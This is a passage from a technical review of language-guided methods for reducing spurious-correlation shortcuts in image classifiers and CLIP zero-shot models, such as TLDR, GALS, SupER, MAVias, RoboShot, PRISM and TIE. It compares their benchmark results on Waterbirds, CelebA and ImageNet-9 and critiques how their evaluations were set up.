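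$$W^\top z_{\text{text}}+b=\big(W^\top z_{\text{image}}+b\big)-W^\top g$$

The last term is the error that comes from using text. Park and colleagues remove it by requiring $W^\top g=0$ when they fit $W$. This constrained fit has an exact solution and needs no gradual training. They estimate $g$ from 1,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes, but ten gave similar results on Waterbirds and CelebA.

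GPT-3.5 then writes up to 200 synonyms for each class and each value of the spurious attribute. TLDR drops a word if CLIP places it closer to another name than to its own, and drops a class word if the classifier assigns it to the wrong class. It pairs every remaining class word with every remaining attribute word, averages each pair's embeddings and converts the result. TLDR then trains the last layer on equal numbers of pairs from each group, including "waterbird" with "forest".

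| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoAnimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.2% | 47.6% | 6.3% |
| DFR, with group-labelled images | 92.5% | 86.6% | 22.4% |
| TLDR | 92.1% | 85.4% | 36.2% |
| GroupDRO | 88.2% | 90.3% | 39.5% |

TLDR's worst-group accuracy is close to DFR's on the two familiar benchmarks and higher on SpuCoAnimals, which has two kinds of birds and two kinds of dogs. DFR probably does badly there because it has few images of the rare groups. But TLDR's gain on SpuCoAnimals came with a drop in average accuracy from 81.3% to 55.8%.

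Text replaces only the rare images, and the conversion still depends on ordinary ones. When Park and colleagues fitted the conversion on captioned photographs of everyday scenes instead of the classifier's own training images, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 5.6%. The choice of words can also matter. Retraining a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings with all 800 generated words gave a worst-group accuracy of 47.1% on Waterbirds, and using only the 545 that passed the check for CLIP and the classifier gave 73.1%. Someone also has to know the type of shortcut in advance, and CLIP's embeddings have to capture the meaning of the words for it.

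Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger*, use text to find the shortcut as well as to correct it. They train a small network on unlabeled images to convert CLIP's image embeddings into the classifier's features. To reduce the modality gap, they subtract the average image embedding from each image embedding and do the same for text. Llama 2 writes descriptions related to the task, and a keyword extractor takes candidate attributes from them. The classifier's last layer then classifies sentences such as "a photo of forest and waterbird". An attribute is suspicious if sentences containing it have a much higher error rate than the class as a whole.

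This works even if the validation set contains no counterexamples. Jiang and colleagues removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the Waterbirds validation set. They then measured what share of the ten images that best matched a discovered attribute came from the right minority group. The share stayed at 95% for their method and fell from 100% to 75% for Domino, which looks for clusters of errors. Random guessing would give 50%. The list of suspicious attributes also included hard-to-interpret words, such as "blue" for blond people, so it needed manual filtering.

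Retraining the last layer on text raised worst-group accuracy from 40.0% to 73.7% on Waterbirds and from 35.6% to 81.6% on CelebA. Text was therefore a good substitute when images were missing, though ordinary retraining of the same layer on validation images did better, reaching 81.3% and 85.5%. *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies text-based training to CLIP itself, again because images of minority groups are scarce and group labels are expensive.

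### Human labels in the choice of settings

Both TLDR and the debugger avoid human group labels in training but use them to choose the final model. For TLDR, Park and colleagues choose the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. For the debugger, Jiang and colleagues save the version of the network with the highest worst-group accuracy. When Park and colleagues trained TLDR to the end instead of stopping at the best point, its worst-group accuracy hardly changed on Waterbirds, but fell from 85.4% to 84.1% on CelebA and from 36.2% to 28.3% on SpuCoAnimals.

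Having group labels in the validation set can matter more than the training method. Zheng and colleagues compared several methods with and without these labels. JTT and LfF both give extra weight to images that a biased model gets wrong.

| Method | Waterbirds, with | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with | CelebA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
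| DFR | 80.2% | 77.4% | 69.4% | 46.0% |
| LBC | 88.1% | 87.3% | 87.4% | 81.2% |

Without group labels, JTT did worse on both datasets than ordinary training, which scored 66.4% and 45.7% in the same comparison. On CelebA, the reason is that only 182 of the 19,867 validation images show blond men. A network that gets all of them wrong loses less than one point of average accuracy, so choosing by average accuracy can favour a network that relies on gender.

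LBC replaces the human labels with words from the captions. For each detected attribute, it computes accuracy on the validation images that have the attribute, then averages these accuracies. Rare attributes count as much as common ones, so mistakes on unusual images have more influence. This works fairly well, but the measure is coarse. When Zheng and colleagues tried six versions of the spuriousness score on Waterbirds, the average ranged only from 94.3% to 95.1%, while worst-group accuracy ranged from 79.2% to 87.3%. The version with the highest average also had the highest worst-group accuracy, but a difference of a few tenths of a point in the average could easily be noise. They also compared different numbers of clusters by worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, so human labels may have influenced the choice of three clusters.

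Using inferred labels for both training and model selection has a further weakness. If the captions never mention the real shortcut, neither the training groups nor the validation groups will reflect it. The selected network can then do well on every inferred group and still fail on images where the shortcut is misleading.

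## Training the network against the named features

Reweighting can only help if the training set contains images that contradict the shortcut. Another approach is to change the loss or the network so that every training image discourages reliance on the wrong features, without dividing the images into groups. The text can name either the features the network should use or the ones it should ignore.

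### Penalizing sensitivity to the background

An early method of this kind names only the object. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, give CLIP the prompts "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird". They then use Grad-CAM, a technique that estimates which regions of an image raised a model's score, to find where CLIP sees the bird. This gives a map $A_i$ for each training image, with values near 1 on the bird and near 0 elsewhere if CLIP gets it right. Their method, GALS, trains a classifier with the loss

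$$\mathcal L=-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i\cdot\log\hat y_i+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\frac{\partial \hat y_i}{\partial x_i}\,(1-A_i)\right|$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss for a batch of $m$ images. The second uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much a small change in that pixel would change the output. Multiplying by $1-A_i$ penalizes this sensitivity outside the bird but not on it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Once trained, the classifier doesn't need CLIP.

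On Waterbirds, GALS raised worst-group accuracy from 73.1% to 76.5%. The gain was much larger, from 34.3% to 56.7%, on a version where every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land. GroupDRO has no minority-group examples to upweight in that version, because two of the four groups are empty.

Petryk and colleagues also trained a background classifier on the second dataset. They kept the training images and labels and changed only the prompts, to phrases such as "a photo of a landscape", which supplied information that the images and labels lacked. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.9% to 80.2%.

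The penalty depends only on where a feature is, so it can't separate two features in the same place. If the task is to recognize blond hair, for example, hair length may reveal gender, but it occupies the same pixels as hair colour, so a map that lets the network use one also lets it use the other. Petryk and colleagues give another example, classifying a person's age when race is the confounding factor. The maps are also coarse, with 49 cells for the whole image. When CLIP highlights the wrong region, the penalty steers the classifier towards it.

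### Guidance from a broader category

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SupER, which also starts from a CLIP map of the object but uses it to divide the network's internal features into two parts. One part is meant to hold features of the superclass, a category that includes all the classes, such as "bird" for waterbirds and landbirds. The other is meant to hold everything else.

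SupER first compresses each image into a list of numbers from which a decoder can reconstruct it, with a penalty that encourages the numbers to vary independently. One classifier predicts the label from the first half of the list and another from the second half. Grad-CAM maps show which regions each classifier uses, and the method compares these with CLIP's map for "a bird":

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ATT}}=\big\|A_{\text{CLIP}}-A_{\text{rel}}\big\|_F^2+\big\|(1-A_{\text{CLIP}})-A_{\text{irr}}\big\|_F^2$$

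Each term sums squared differences over the image. The first pulls the "relevant" classifier towards the bird, and the second pulls the "irrelevant" one towards the rest. Liu and colleagues subtract the map from 1 instead of prompting for "not a bird" because CLIP handles negation poorly. At test time, they use only the relevant classifier.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds and on the version with a perfect correlation. In the last row, the classifier was trained and tested on images with the backgrounds removed.

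| Method | Ordinary Waterbirds | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| GALS | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| GroupDRO, with group labels | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| Ordinary training, birds only | 85.6% | 83.0% |

SupER's advantage is greatest when two groups are missing. Its scores are far above CLIP's zero-shot result of 41.6% on the ordinary version. CLIP's associations between kinds of birds and backgrounds matter less here because the prompt "a bird" is the same for both classes.

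Liu and colleagues present the last row as a ceiling and suggest that methods which exceed it may have overfitted to the benchmark. That is possible, but the birds-only classifier was trained normally on a set with only 23% waterbirds, so it was probably biased towards "landbird". GroupDRO also corrects for this imbalance, which could explain why it does better.

Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of superclass. Replacing "bird" with "animal" lowered worst-group accuracy by 29.2 points on the ordinary version and 44.8 points on the other, enough to erase the gain over ordinary training. "Waterfowl" and "songbird", which each cover only some of the birds, lowered it by less than three points. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop with "animal" to a looser match between the word and the visual features. A language model suggested "bird" when they gave it the class names, so a good word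 may not be hard to find.

SupER also used human group labels indirectly. Liu and colleagues stopped training when worst-group accuracy peaked on the validation set, which includes the two groups missing from the training data. They say they did this only for a fair comparison with earlier work.

Shortcuts within the superclass are a harder problem, and the theory behind SupER helps explain why. Liu and colleagues analyse a linear model with two features that have correlation $\rho$ in training but are uncorrelated in testing. If we know which feature produces the label, it is better to drop the other. When each feature has the same variance in testing as in training, keeping the unnecessary one multiplies the expected excess error by $2/(1-\rho^2)$, or about 20 for $\rho=0.95$. If we don't know which feature produces the label, using only one risks an error that more data cannot remove,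 so with enough data it is safer to use both.

SupER therefore discards features outside the superclass and spreads its reliance across the features inside it. For the superclass "human", it keeps age, gender and hair colour, even if one of them is the shortcut. On a set of faces in which age and gender almost always coincided, SupER correctly classified 62.8% of the images that broke the pattern, compared with 57.0% for ordinary training and 63.1% for the best competing method. On CelebA, Liu and colleagues report results for SupER only in combination with the reweighting method JTT. The combination reached 83.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 80.7% for JTT alone.

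### A second branch for the irrelevant tags

*MAVias* names what the network should ignore, and doesn't require it to be in a different place from the object. After a language model has picked out the tags that are irrelevant to the class, the method puts those of each image into one sentence, such as "a photo of water, sky, stone", and embeds it. A small trainable layer converts the embedding $e$ into the same kind of features that the main network extracts from the image. Both sets of features go through the same final layer, and the method adds the resulting scores (logits):

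$$z=z_{\text{main}}+z_{\text{tag}}$$

Training minimizes the classification loss on the sum of the main network's and the tag branch's outputs. The tag branch is meant to account for whatever the irrelevant tags can predict, leaving the main network to learn the rest. Only the main network is used at test time.

The gradient shows how this works. If $p_k$ is the probability that the summed scores give to class $k$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the main network's score for that class is

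$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z_{\text{main}}(k)}=p_k-\mathbb 1[k=y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. When the tag branch already predicts the correct class with confidence, the derivative is close to zero and the main network learns little from the image. When the tags point to the wrong class, the derivative is large.

In Waterbirds, for example, 1,057 of the 1,241 training images with water show waterbirds, so a tag branch that had learned only these frequencies would favour "waterbird" by $\log(1057/184)=1.75$. For land, it would favour "landbird" by 4.13. The table shows how strongly the derivative pushes towards the correct class when the main network has learned nothing yet and gives both classes equal scores.

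| Group | Images | Push per image | Total push | Total push without the tag branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.148 | 157 | 529 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0.852 | 157 | 92 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0.984 | 55 | 28 |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.016 | 55 | 1,749 |

Without the tag branch, images with water push the main network much more strongly towards "waterbird" than towards "landbird", so it learns to use the water. The tag branch makes the two pushes equal on each background, so the network can still reduce the loss by using features that distinguish the birds, but not by using features that indicate only the background.

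Sarridis and colleagues also justify the sum with probabilities. Let $b$ stand for the irrelevant attributes, and suppose $z_{\text{main}}$ is right for data in which $b$ says nothing about the class. The probabilities in the biased training data are then

$$p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(z_{\text{main}}(y)+\log p_{\text{train}}(y\mid b)\big)$$

so the tag branch should supply the second term. If the language model has mistaken a core feature for an irrelevant one, the tag branch absorbs that as well.

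### Keeping the main network from taking over

The classification loss determines only the sum of the two scores. The main network can see the water too, and nothing in that loss prevents it from learning the shortcut before the tag branch does. Sarridis and colleagues therefore add an alignment loss with a small weight:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=\tfrac12\big(\|z_{\text{main}}\|-\lambda\|z_{\text{tag}}\|\big)^2$$

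With $\lambda$ below 1, the loss encourages the main network's scores to be smaller than the tag branch's. For Waterbirds, $\lambda$ is 0.6. Adding the loss raised worst-group accuracy from 89.4% to 93.7% and lowered average accuracy from 95.2% to 94.5%.

The alignment loss may also increase the influence of unusual images on training. Suppose the tags of a waterbird on land favour "landbird". If the main network's scores can be only 0.6 times as large as the tag scores, the sum of the two still favours "landbird" and the derivative stays high. In practice the limit is soft, so the main network can exceed it.

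The result of 93.7% is higher than those the *MAVias* comparison lists for two methods that use human group labels, GroupDRO (90.6%) and DFR (92.9%). The best earlier method without such labels reached 88.7%. Using BERT, a language model trained without images, for the embedding still gave 91.7%. However, Sarridis and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ and the loss weight by grid search. They show the effect of these settings on Waterbirds by worst-group accuracy on the standard groups, so human labels may have influenced the values chosen.

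On a version of CelebA with a stronger correlation between gender and blond hair, accuracy on the images that contradict the correlation was 87.1%, compared with 84.9% for the best competing method that didn't use group labels. These figures aren't comparable with the worst-group figures for CelebA in other papers. The task is unclear, because the main text gives hair colour as the target and the supplement gives gender.

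### Changed backgrounds in ImageNet-9

ImageNet-9 has no known spurious attribute for each class, but it comes with test sets that alter the object or the background. The table compares *MAVias* with ordinary training and with spectral decoupling, which penalizes large scores and uses no language. In the three tests without the object, lower accuracy is better because it suggests less use of the background.

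| Test images | Better if | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling | MAVias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object on a background from a random class | higher | 85.1% | 88.9% | 89.6% |
| Object on a background from the next class | higher | 82.7% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| Object cut out, leaving a black silhouette | lower | 64.2% | 62.6% | 53.0% |
| Object hidden by a black box | lower | 35.2% | 31.4% | 21.8% |
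| Object replaced by background texture | lower | 44.7% | 40.8% | 32.5% |
| Object on black | higher | 93.1% | 93.7% | 91.9% |
| Original images | higher | 97.7% | 98.2% | 96.9% |

The *MAVias* classifier depends less on the background than the others. When a black box hides the object, the classifier's accuracy is 21.8%, still above the 11% expected from guessing among nine classes. The silhouette test is harder to interpret because the outline still shows the object's shape, so part of the drop in accuracy could come from the classifier using shape less.

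Accuracy on the original images was 0.8 points lower than with ordinary training. This is expected, since the usual background helps a model classify ordinary photographs. The drop in accuracy on objects against black is more concerning, because those images have no background that could have helped the ordinarily trained model.

Spectral decoupling achieved most of the same gain on changed backgrounds without any tags, and did slightly better than ordinary training on both other tests. The alignment loss in *MAVias* also limits the size of the main network's scores, so some of its benefit may not come from the tags. The tags clearly help, since results on Waterbirds were much worse with only a fifth of the tag vocabulary. Training with the tags shuffled between images would help separate the two effects.

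### Test groups made from the method's own tags

Sarridis and colleagues argue that the standard groups cover only one predefined bias, and propose an "open-set" test that covers more. They split each class by whether an image has at least one of the irrelevant tags that seem to help an ordinary classifier. Worst-group accuracy on these groups was as follows.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
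| LfF | 30.0% | 14.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 35.0% | 13.3% |
| JTT | 64.7% | 31.5% |
| MAVias | 75.4% | 66.7% |

The comparison favours *MAVias* because the same tagger and language model define both what it trains against and what the test measures. If a shortcut has no tag, *MAVias* does not train against it, but the test does not measure it either, so the omission does not lower its score. The other methods lose points for relying on any tag that the language model classified as irrelevant, including debatable ones such as "perch" for landbirds.

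Model selection may also have hurt the competing methods. For this test, Sarridis and colleagues used overall accuracy to decide when to stop training each method. That is fair for methods that claim to need no group labels, but Zheng and colleagues found that JTT does about as badly on the standard Waterbirds groups when its settings are chosen without such labels. JTT's 64.7% here may therefore have little to do with the new groups.

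Some groups may also be very small. Sarridis and colleagues didn't use this test on ImageNet-9 because several classes had fewer than four images without the tags. On Waterbirds, the worst group may have had only eight images, in which case a single image would change the score by 12.5 points. Debian, a competing method, scored exactly 37.5% in all five runs, and the averages of 30.0% and 35.0% in the table would also fit a group of that size.

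The method scores 75.4% on these groups, 18 points lower than its 93.7% on the standard ones. The classifier may still rely on some of the tags it trained against, or images without any of the usual tags may be hard to recognize. Either way, the 75.4% does not measure how well the method handles unknown shortcuts. The 93.7% is better evidence that the method works, because the standard groups were defined independently of its tags, but it covers only backgrounds.

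### Language guidance that names no spurious attribute

If language improved a network's features in general, naming attributes might be unnecessary. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tested two ways of using a language model without naming any spurious attribute. Explicit guidance embeds a description of each class and adds a loss that compares two tables of similarities:

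$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{N^2}\big\|S_v-S_l\big\|^2$$

For a batch of $N$ images, $S_v$ contains the cosine similarity between the network's features for every pair of images, and $S_l$ contains the similarity between their class descriptions. Implicit guidance passes the image encoder's features through a frozen block from a language model before they reach the classifier, and it doesn't use a loss based on these similarities.

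Both helped, but the Waterbirds results remained poor. Skewed-CelebA is a version of CelebA whose training set consists mainly of blond women and non-blond men.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Landbirds on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Skewed-CelebA: blond men | 56.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
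| Skewed-CelebA: women, not blond | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |

The baseline on Waterbirds is far below those in the other papers, so only the changes from it are informative. The gains for waterbirds on land were 5.6 and 7.6 points, while SupER gained 19.5 points in the worst group.

Explicit guidance does little with two classes because the descriptions of "waterbird" and "landbird" give only one similarity value. The loss therefore requires only that images of the two classes be that similar and that images of the same class be alike. Background features meet both requirements for 95% of the training images, so the loss adds almost no information to the labels about which property of the image the network should use.

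Implicit guidance includes no description of the task, so something else must explain its larger gains on three of the four groups. Gowda and colleagues suggest that the language block reshapes the image features according to structure it learned from text. The extra layers might also help for reasons unrelated to language, which could be tested by replacing the language block with a frozen block of random weights.

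## Removing named directions from the embeddings of vision-language models

A zero-shot classifier made from CLIP also relies on shortcuts, but retraining it would give up its main advantage, which is that it needs no training. Its class weights are embeddings of sentences such as "a photo of a waterbird", so one can correct them directly with text. If the waterbird embedding partly encodes the sea, the correction is to embed a description of the sea and remove that direction from the waterbird embedding, which leaves the network unchanged.

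Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) measured this bias in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*. The embedding for "landbird" had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to land backgrounds and 0.66 to water backgrounds. For "waterbird", the similarities were 0.65 to land and 0.70 to water.

### Projecting out a description

To remove the lean, they embed descriptions of the spurious attribute, such as "This is a picture of a forest" and "This is a picture of an ocean", and make these embeddings the columns of a matrix $A$. They then multiply each class embedding by

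$$P=I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

The projection $P$ removes the part of a vector $z$ that is a combination of the columns and keeps the part at right angles to all of them. With a single column $a$ of length 1, $Pz=z-(a\cdot z)\,a$.

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, one for the background (positive for water) and one for the bird (positive for waterbirds). Let the class embeddings be $(0.8,\,0.6)$ for "waterbird" and $(-0.8,\,-0.6)$ for "landbird". A waterbird on land might be at $x=(-0.8,\,0.6)$. Its score for "waterbird" is $-0.64+0.36=-0.28$ and its score for "landbird" is $0.28$, so the classifier gets it wrong. If the description of water is $a=(1,\,0)$, then

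$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the class embeddings become $(0,\,0.6)$ and $(0,\,-0.6)$. The scores are now $0.36$ and $-0.36$, and the prediction is right. Projecting the image as well would give the same scores, because $(Px)\cdot(Pw)=x\cdot(Pw)$ for any projection of this kind.

The embedding of a real description rarely captures only the attribute it names. Texts about water often mention waterbirds, so the embedding of a water description might be $a=(0.96,\,0.28)$. The projected waterbird embedding is then about $(-0.10,\,0.34)$, which has lost over 40% of its bird component and leans slightly towards land.

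### The calibrated version

Chuang and colleagues expected plain projection to be imprecise, since a few sentences may describe an attribute badly. They therefore added pairs of sentences that should mean the same once the background is gone, such as "This is a picture of a landbird in the ocean" and "This is a picture of a landbird in the forest". The calibrated matrix $P^*$ stays close to $P$ but brings the embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$ of each pair in the set $S$ closer together:

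$$P^*=\arg\min_{Q}\ \|Q-P\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\|Qz_i-Qz_j\|^2$$

The solution needs no gradual training. If $D$ is the matrix whose columns are the differences between the two embeddings of each pair, it is

$$P^*=P\Big(I+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\,DD^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

With one pair whose embeddings differ by $d$, the factor in brackets divides the component along $d$ by $1+\lambda\|d\|^2$ and leaves everything at right angles to $d$ unchanged. If $\lambda$ is 1,000 and $\|d\|^2$ is 0.1, the divisor is 101. Both sentences in the pair mention a landbird, so most of the bird's contribution to the embeddings cancels out in the difference.

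The table shows the results for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 39.6% | 77.3% | 75.9% | 82.3% |
| Plain projection | 48.1% | 83.6% | 61.4% | 86.4% |
| Calibrated projection | 74.0% | 78.7% | 82.2% | 84.4% |

On CelebA, plain projection lowered worst-group accuracy by 14.5 points but raised average accuracy, so the average alone would have suggested an improvement. Calibration reversed the loss with just two pairs of sentences, one for dark hair and one for blond hair. The pairs had to include the class names; without them, worst-group accuracy was 57.5% on Waterbirds and 52.8% on CelebA. Chuang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ after seeing worst-group accuracy rise with it, so human group labels probably influenced the choice.

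With the larger image encoder ViT-L/14, calibration raised worst-group accuracy from 45.3% to 68.8% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 76.1% on CelebA. The paper's figure of 61.4% for plain projection on Waterbirds with this encoder is doubtful, because the worst-group accuracy, average and gap are all identical to those for ResNet-50 on CelebA, and Molahasani and colleagues list 45.3% instead.

### Adding keywords to the prompts

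Kim and colleagues use a simpler method that needs no matrix. They write each class prompt several times with different attributes, such as "a photo of a waterbird in the forest" and "a photo of a waterbird in the ocean", and average the embeddings. Both classes get the same mixture of backgrounds, so neither class's average should be much closer than the other's to the embedding of an ocean background.

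The table shows worst-group accuracy with B2T keywords that match the classifier's errors (those with a positive CLIP score), with B2T keywords that don't, and with the datasets' own group names, such as "water background".

| Words added to the prompts | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 76.2% |
| Group names | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| Keywords that match the errors | 61.7% | 80.0% |
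| Keywords unrelated to the errors | 45.4% | 72.9% |

Specific words did better than the general group names. The drop in the last row, which used unrelated keywords, shows that longer prompts don't help by themselves. Part of that drop may come from awkward wording, though, because one of the unrelated keywords is "bird", which produces the phrase "a waterbird in the bird". El Kayouhi and colleagues tried to reproduce B2T and only partly confirmed that keywords improve CLIP's accuracy.

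The averaging seems to matter. In *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023) tested prompts that treated each of the four Waterbirds groups as a separate label, such as "waterbird with land background". Worst-group accuracy rose from 27.9% to 43.5% with a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, but fell from 27.3% to 10.4% with ViT-L/14 and from 50.3% to 5.8% with ALIGN, a similar model from Google.

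### RoboShot

Their own method, RoboShot, gets its words from a language model and changes the image embeddings. For Waterbirds, they ask ChatGPT for the spurious differences between the two classes and get pairs such as "water background" and "land background". The difference between the two embeddings, scaled to length 1, is a harmful direction $v$. A second question about the true characteristics gives pairs such as "short beak" and "long beak", and thus a helpful direction $u$. RoboShot removes the first from the image embedding $x$ and then boosts the second:

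$$x\leftarrow x-(x\cdot v)\,v,\qquad x\leftarrow x+(x\cdot u)\,u$$

The first step is a projection, so on its own it ranks the classes just as projecting the class embeddings would. The second step doubles the component along $u$. Adila and colleagues prove that, under a simple noise model, the harmful component disappears on average if the language model's answers identify it perfectly, and that more of it remains as the answers get noisier.

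On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, removing the harmful directions raised worst-group accuracy from 27.3% to 35.8%, and boosting only the helpful ones raised it to 29.8%. Doing both raised it to 45.2% but lowered average accuracy from 88.7% to 79.9%. With ALIGN, RoboShot lowered worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 41.0% and average accuracy from 72.0% to 50.9%.

The results depended a good deal on the choice of language model. With ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, plain CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 27.9%. ChatGPT's answers raised it to 54.4%, while answers from three weaker models raised it only to between 32.4% and 39.9%. On CelebA, answers from Flan-T5, one of the weaker models, lowered worst-group accuracy from 72.7% to 68.2%.

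### PRISM's fixed and learned projections

PRISM uses a language model to suggest biases from the class names alone, and it has two versions. PRISM-mini uses the formula for $P$ above, with the suggested attributes as the columns of $A$. Molahasani and colleagues apply $P$ to the image embeddings as well as the text embeddings, but also applying it to the images does not change the ranking of the classes.

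PRISM-mini is therefore nearly the same method as plain projection with different words, so comparing the two shows how much the words matter. With ResNet-50 on CelebA, zero-shot accuracy in the worst group before projection was almost identical in the two papers, at 75.8% and 75.9%. After projection, it fell to 70.3% with PRISM-mini and to 61.4% with the sentences of Chuang and colleagues.

The full version learns $P$ from the language model's scene descriptions. Let $s(t,t')$ be the similarity of two descriptions after the projection. The loss has two parts:

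$$\mathcal L=\underset{\text{same class, different attribute}}{\text{average}}\big[1-s(t,t')\big]+\underset{\text{different class, same attribute}}{\text{average}}\max\big(0,\ s(t,t')-m\big)$$

The first part brings the descriptions of a camel in the desert and a camel among bamboo closer together, much as calibration does. On its own, it could succeed by making all descriptions alike. The second part prevents this by penalizing the similarity between descriptions of a camel and a panda in the same desert if it exceeds a margin $m$.

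With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 36.4% for plain CLIP, 69.5% for PRISM-mini and 84.2% for the learned projection. On CelebA, the figures were 72.8%, 82.6% and 84.0%. Average accuracy on Waterbirds also rose, from 89.3% to 93.6%. With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the learned projection had lower worst-group accuracy than calibrated projection (70.2% versus 74.0%), although its average accuracy was 13 points higher. Molahasani and colleagues also report that the margin and the number of descriptions both affect worst-group accuracy, and it is hard to choose their values without group labels.

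### Moving the images instead of projecting them

Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, object that projection distorts the image embeddings and makes them less diverse. Their method, TIE, shifts all images with the same background by the same amount. It embeds a sentence such as "a photo with a water background", scales the result to length 1 to get $v_a$, and computes

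$$\lambda_a=\mathbb E\big[h\cdot v_a\big],\qquad h\leftarrow h-\lambda_a v_a$$

where $h$ is the embedding of an image with background $a$ and the average is over all such images. If three images on water have components of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 along $v_a$, the shift changes these to −0.05, 0 and 0.05. Projection would make all three zero.

With two classes, the shift is equivalent to setting a separate decision threshold for each background. It changes the difference between an image's two class scores by $\lambda_a\,(w_1-w_2)\cdot v_a$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the class embeddings, which is the same amount for every image on that background. An imprecise $v_a$ can misplace the threshold but can't reorder the images within a background, whereas projection can. This fits the theoretical comparison by Lu and colleagues, in which RoboShot does better only if the spurious direction is almost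 exactly right.

However, TIE needs to know the background of each image. A variant, TIE\*, infers it with CLIP by choosing the background sentence closest to the image. Both also need a collection of images to estimate $\lambda_a$.

### Choosing a prompt without naming an attribute

*SAGE: Spuriousness-Aware Guided Prompt Exploration for Mitigating Multimodal Bias* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects a prompt template for each image from 80 general ones, such as "a photo of a {label}". For each template, it computes the gap between the image's highest and lowest class similarity, then classifies the image with the template that has the largest gap. The method uses no attributes and no language model, and is unrelated to the *SAGE* of Luo and colleagues.

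The argument for the method is that a biased prompt makes the class scores similar, so a large gap suggests that the prompt captures the class itself. But bias could also produce a large gap, for example if a waterbird in a dense forest matched "landbird" strongly because of the forest. The paper's own proof that bias leads to wrong predictions assumes a similar case, in which the true class gets a probability near zero. The evidence for the method is mainly empirical. On CelebA, templates with larger gaps tended to have higher worst-group accuracy in all five models tested.

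Averaged over those models, worst-group accuracy was as follows.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.7% | 75.3% |
| RoboShot | 41.5% | 79.5% |
| TIE\* | 38.4% | 69.8% |
| Average of all 80 templates | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| A random template | 40.1% | 74.9% |
| Template with the largest gap | 44.9% | 80.6% |

On Waterbirds, a random template already did 3.4 points better than the standard prompt, so selecting the template accounts for only part of the gain. With ResNet-50, the selected template did worse than a random one, at 41.3% compared with 45.8%. The results of TIE\* also varied widely. With AltCLIP, another CLIP-like model, TIE\* lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 80.2% to 48.6%.

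### Results on the same model

Comparing these methods across papers is risky because even the reported baselines differ. For plain CLIP with ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, the reported worst-group accuracies range from 27.3% to 45.3%. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists several of the methods together for this encoder. "Ideal words" is an earlier method that, like keyword prompting, averages prompts with different attributes.

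| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 31.9% | 73.4% |
| Ideal words | 64.2% | 76.7% |
| Calibrated projection | 58.9% | 77.7% |
| RoboShot | 45.2% | 82.6% |
| TIE\*, inferred attributes | 61.6% | 82.0% |
| TIE, true attributes | 78.8% | 84.6% |

Among the methods that work without attribute labels, simple averaging is best on Waterbirds and RoboShot is best on CelebA. The ranking also changes with the model. With ResNet-50, averaging reached only 39.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 60.8% for calibrated projection. Giving TIE the true background labels raises its score by 17 points on Waterbirds, but true gender labels add less than three points on CelebA, where CLIP can easily recognize gender.

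Ye and colleagues report a different figure for TIE\* with ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, 39.1% instead of 61.6%. The two papers may have used different prompts or versions of the model.

### Why a text direction can miss

All the methods that name an attribute assume that a direction found in text corresponds to the same property in images, but a modality gap separates text embeddings from image embeddings. If the gap were constant, it would cancel out in the difference between two sentence embeddings, which favours RoboShot and the calibration pairs. The embedding of a single sentence, as used in plain projection and TIE, still includes everything that texts have in common. Even taking a difference works only to the extent that the gap is constant, and a short phrase like "water background" may not cover everything in a photograph of a harbour.

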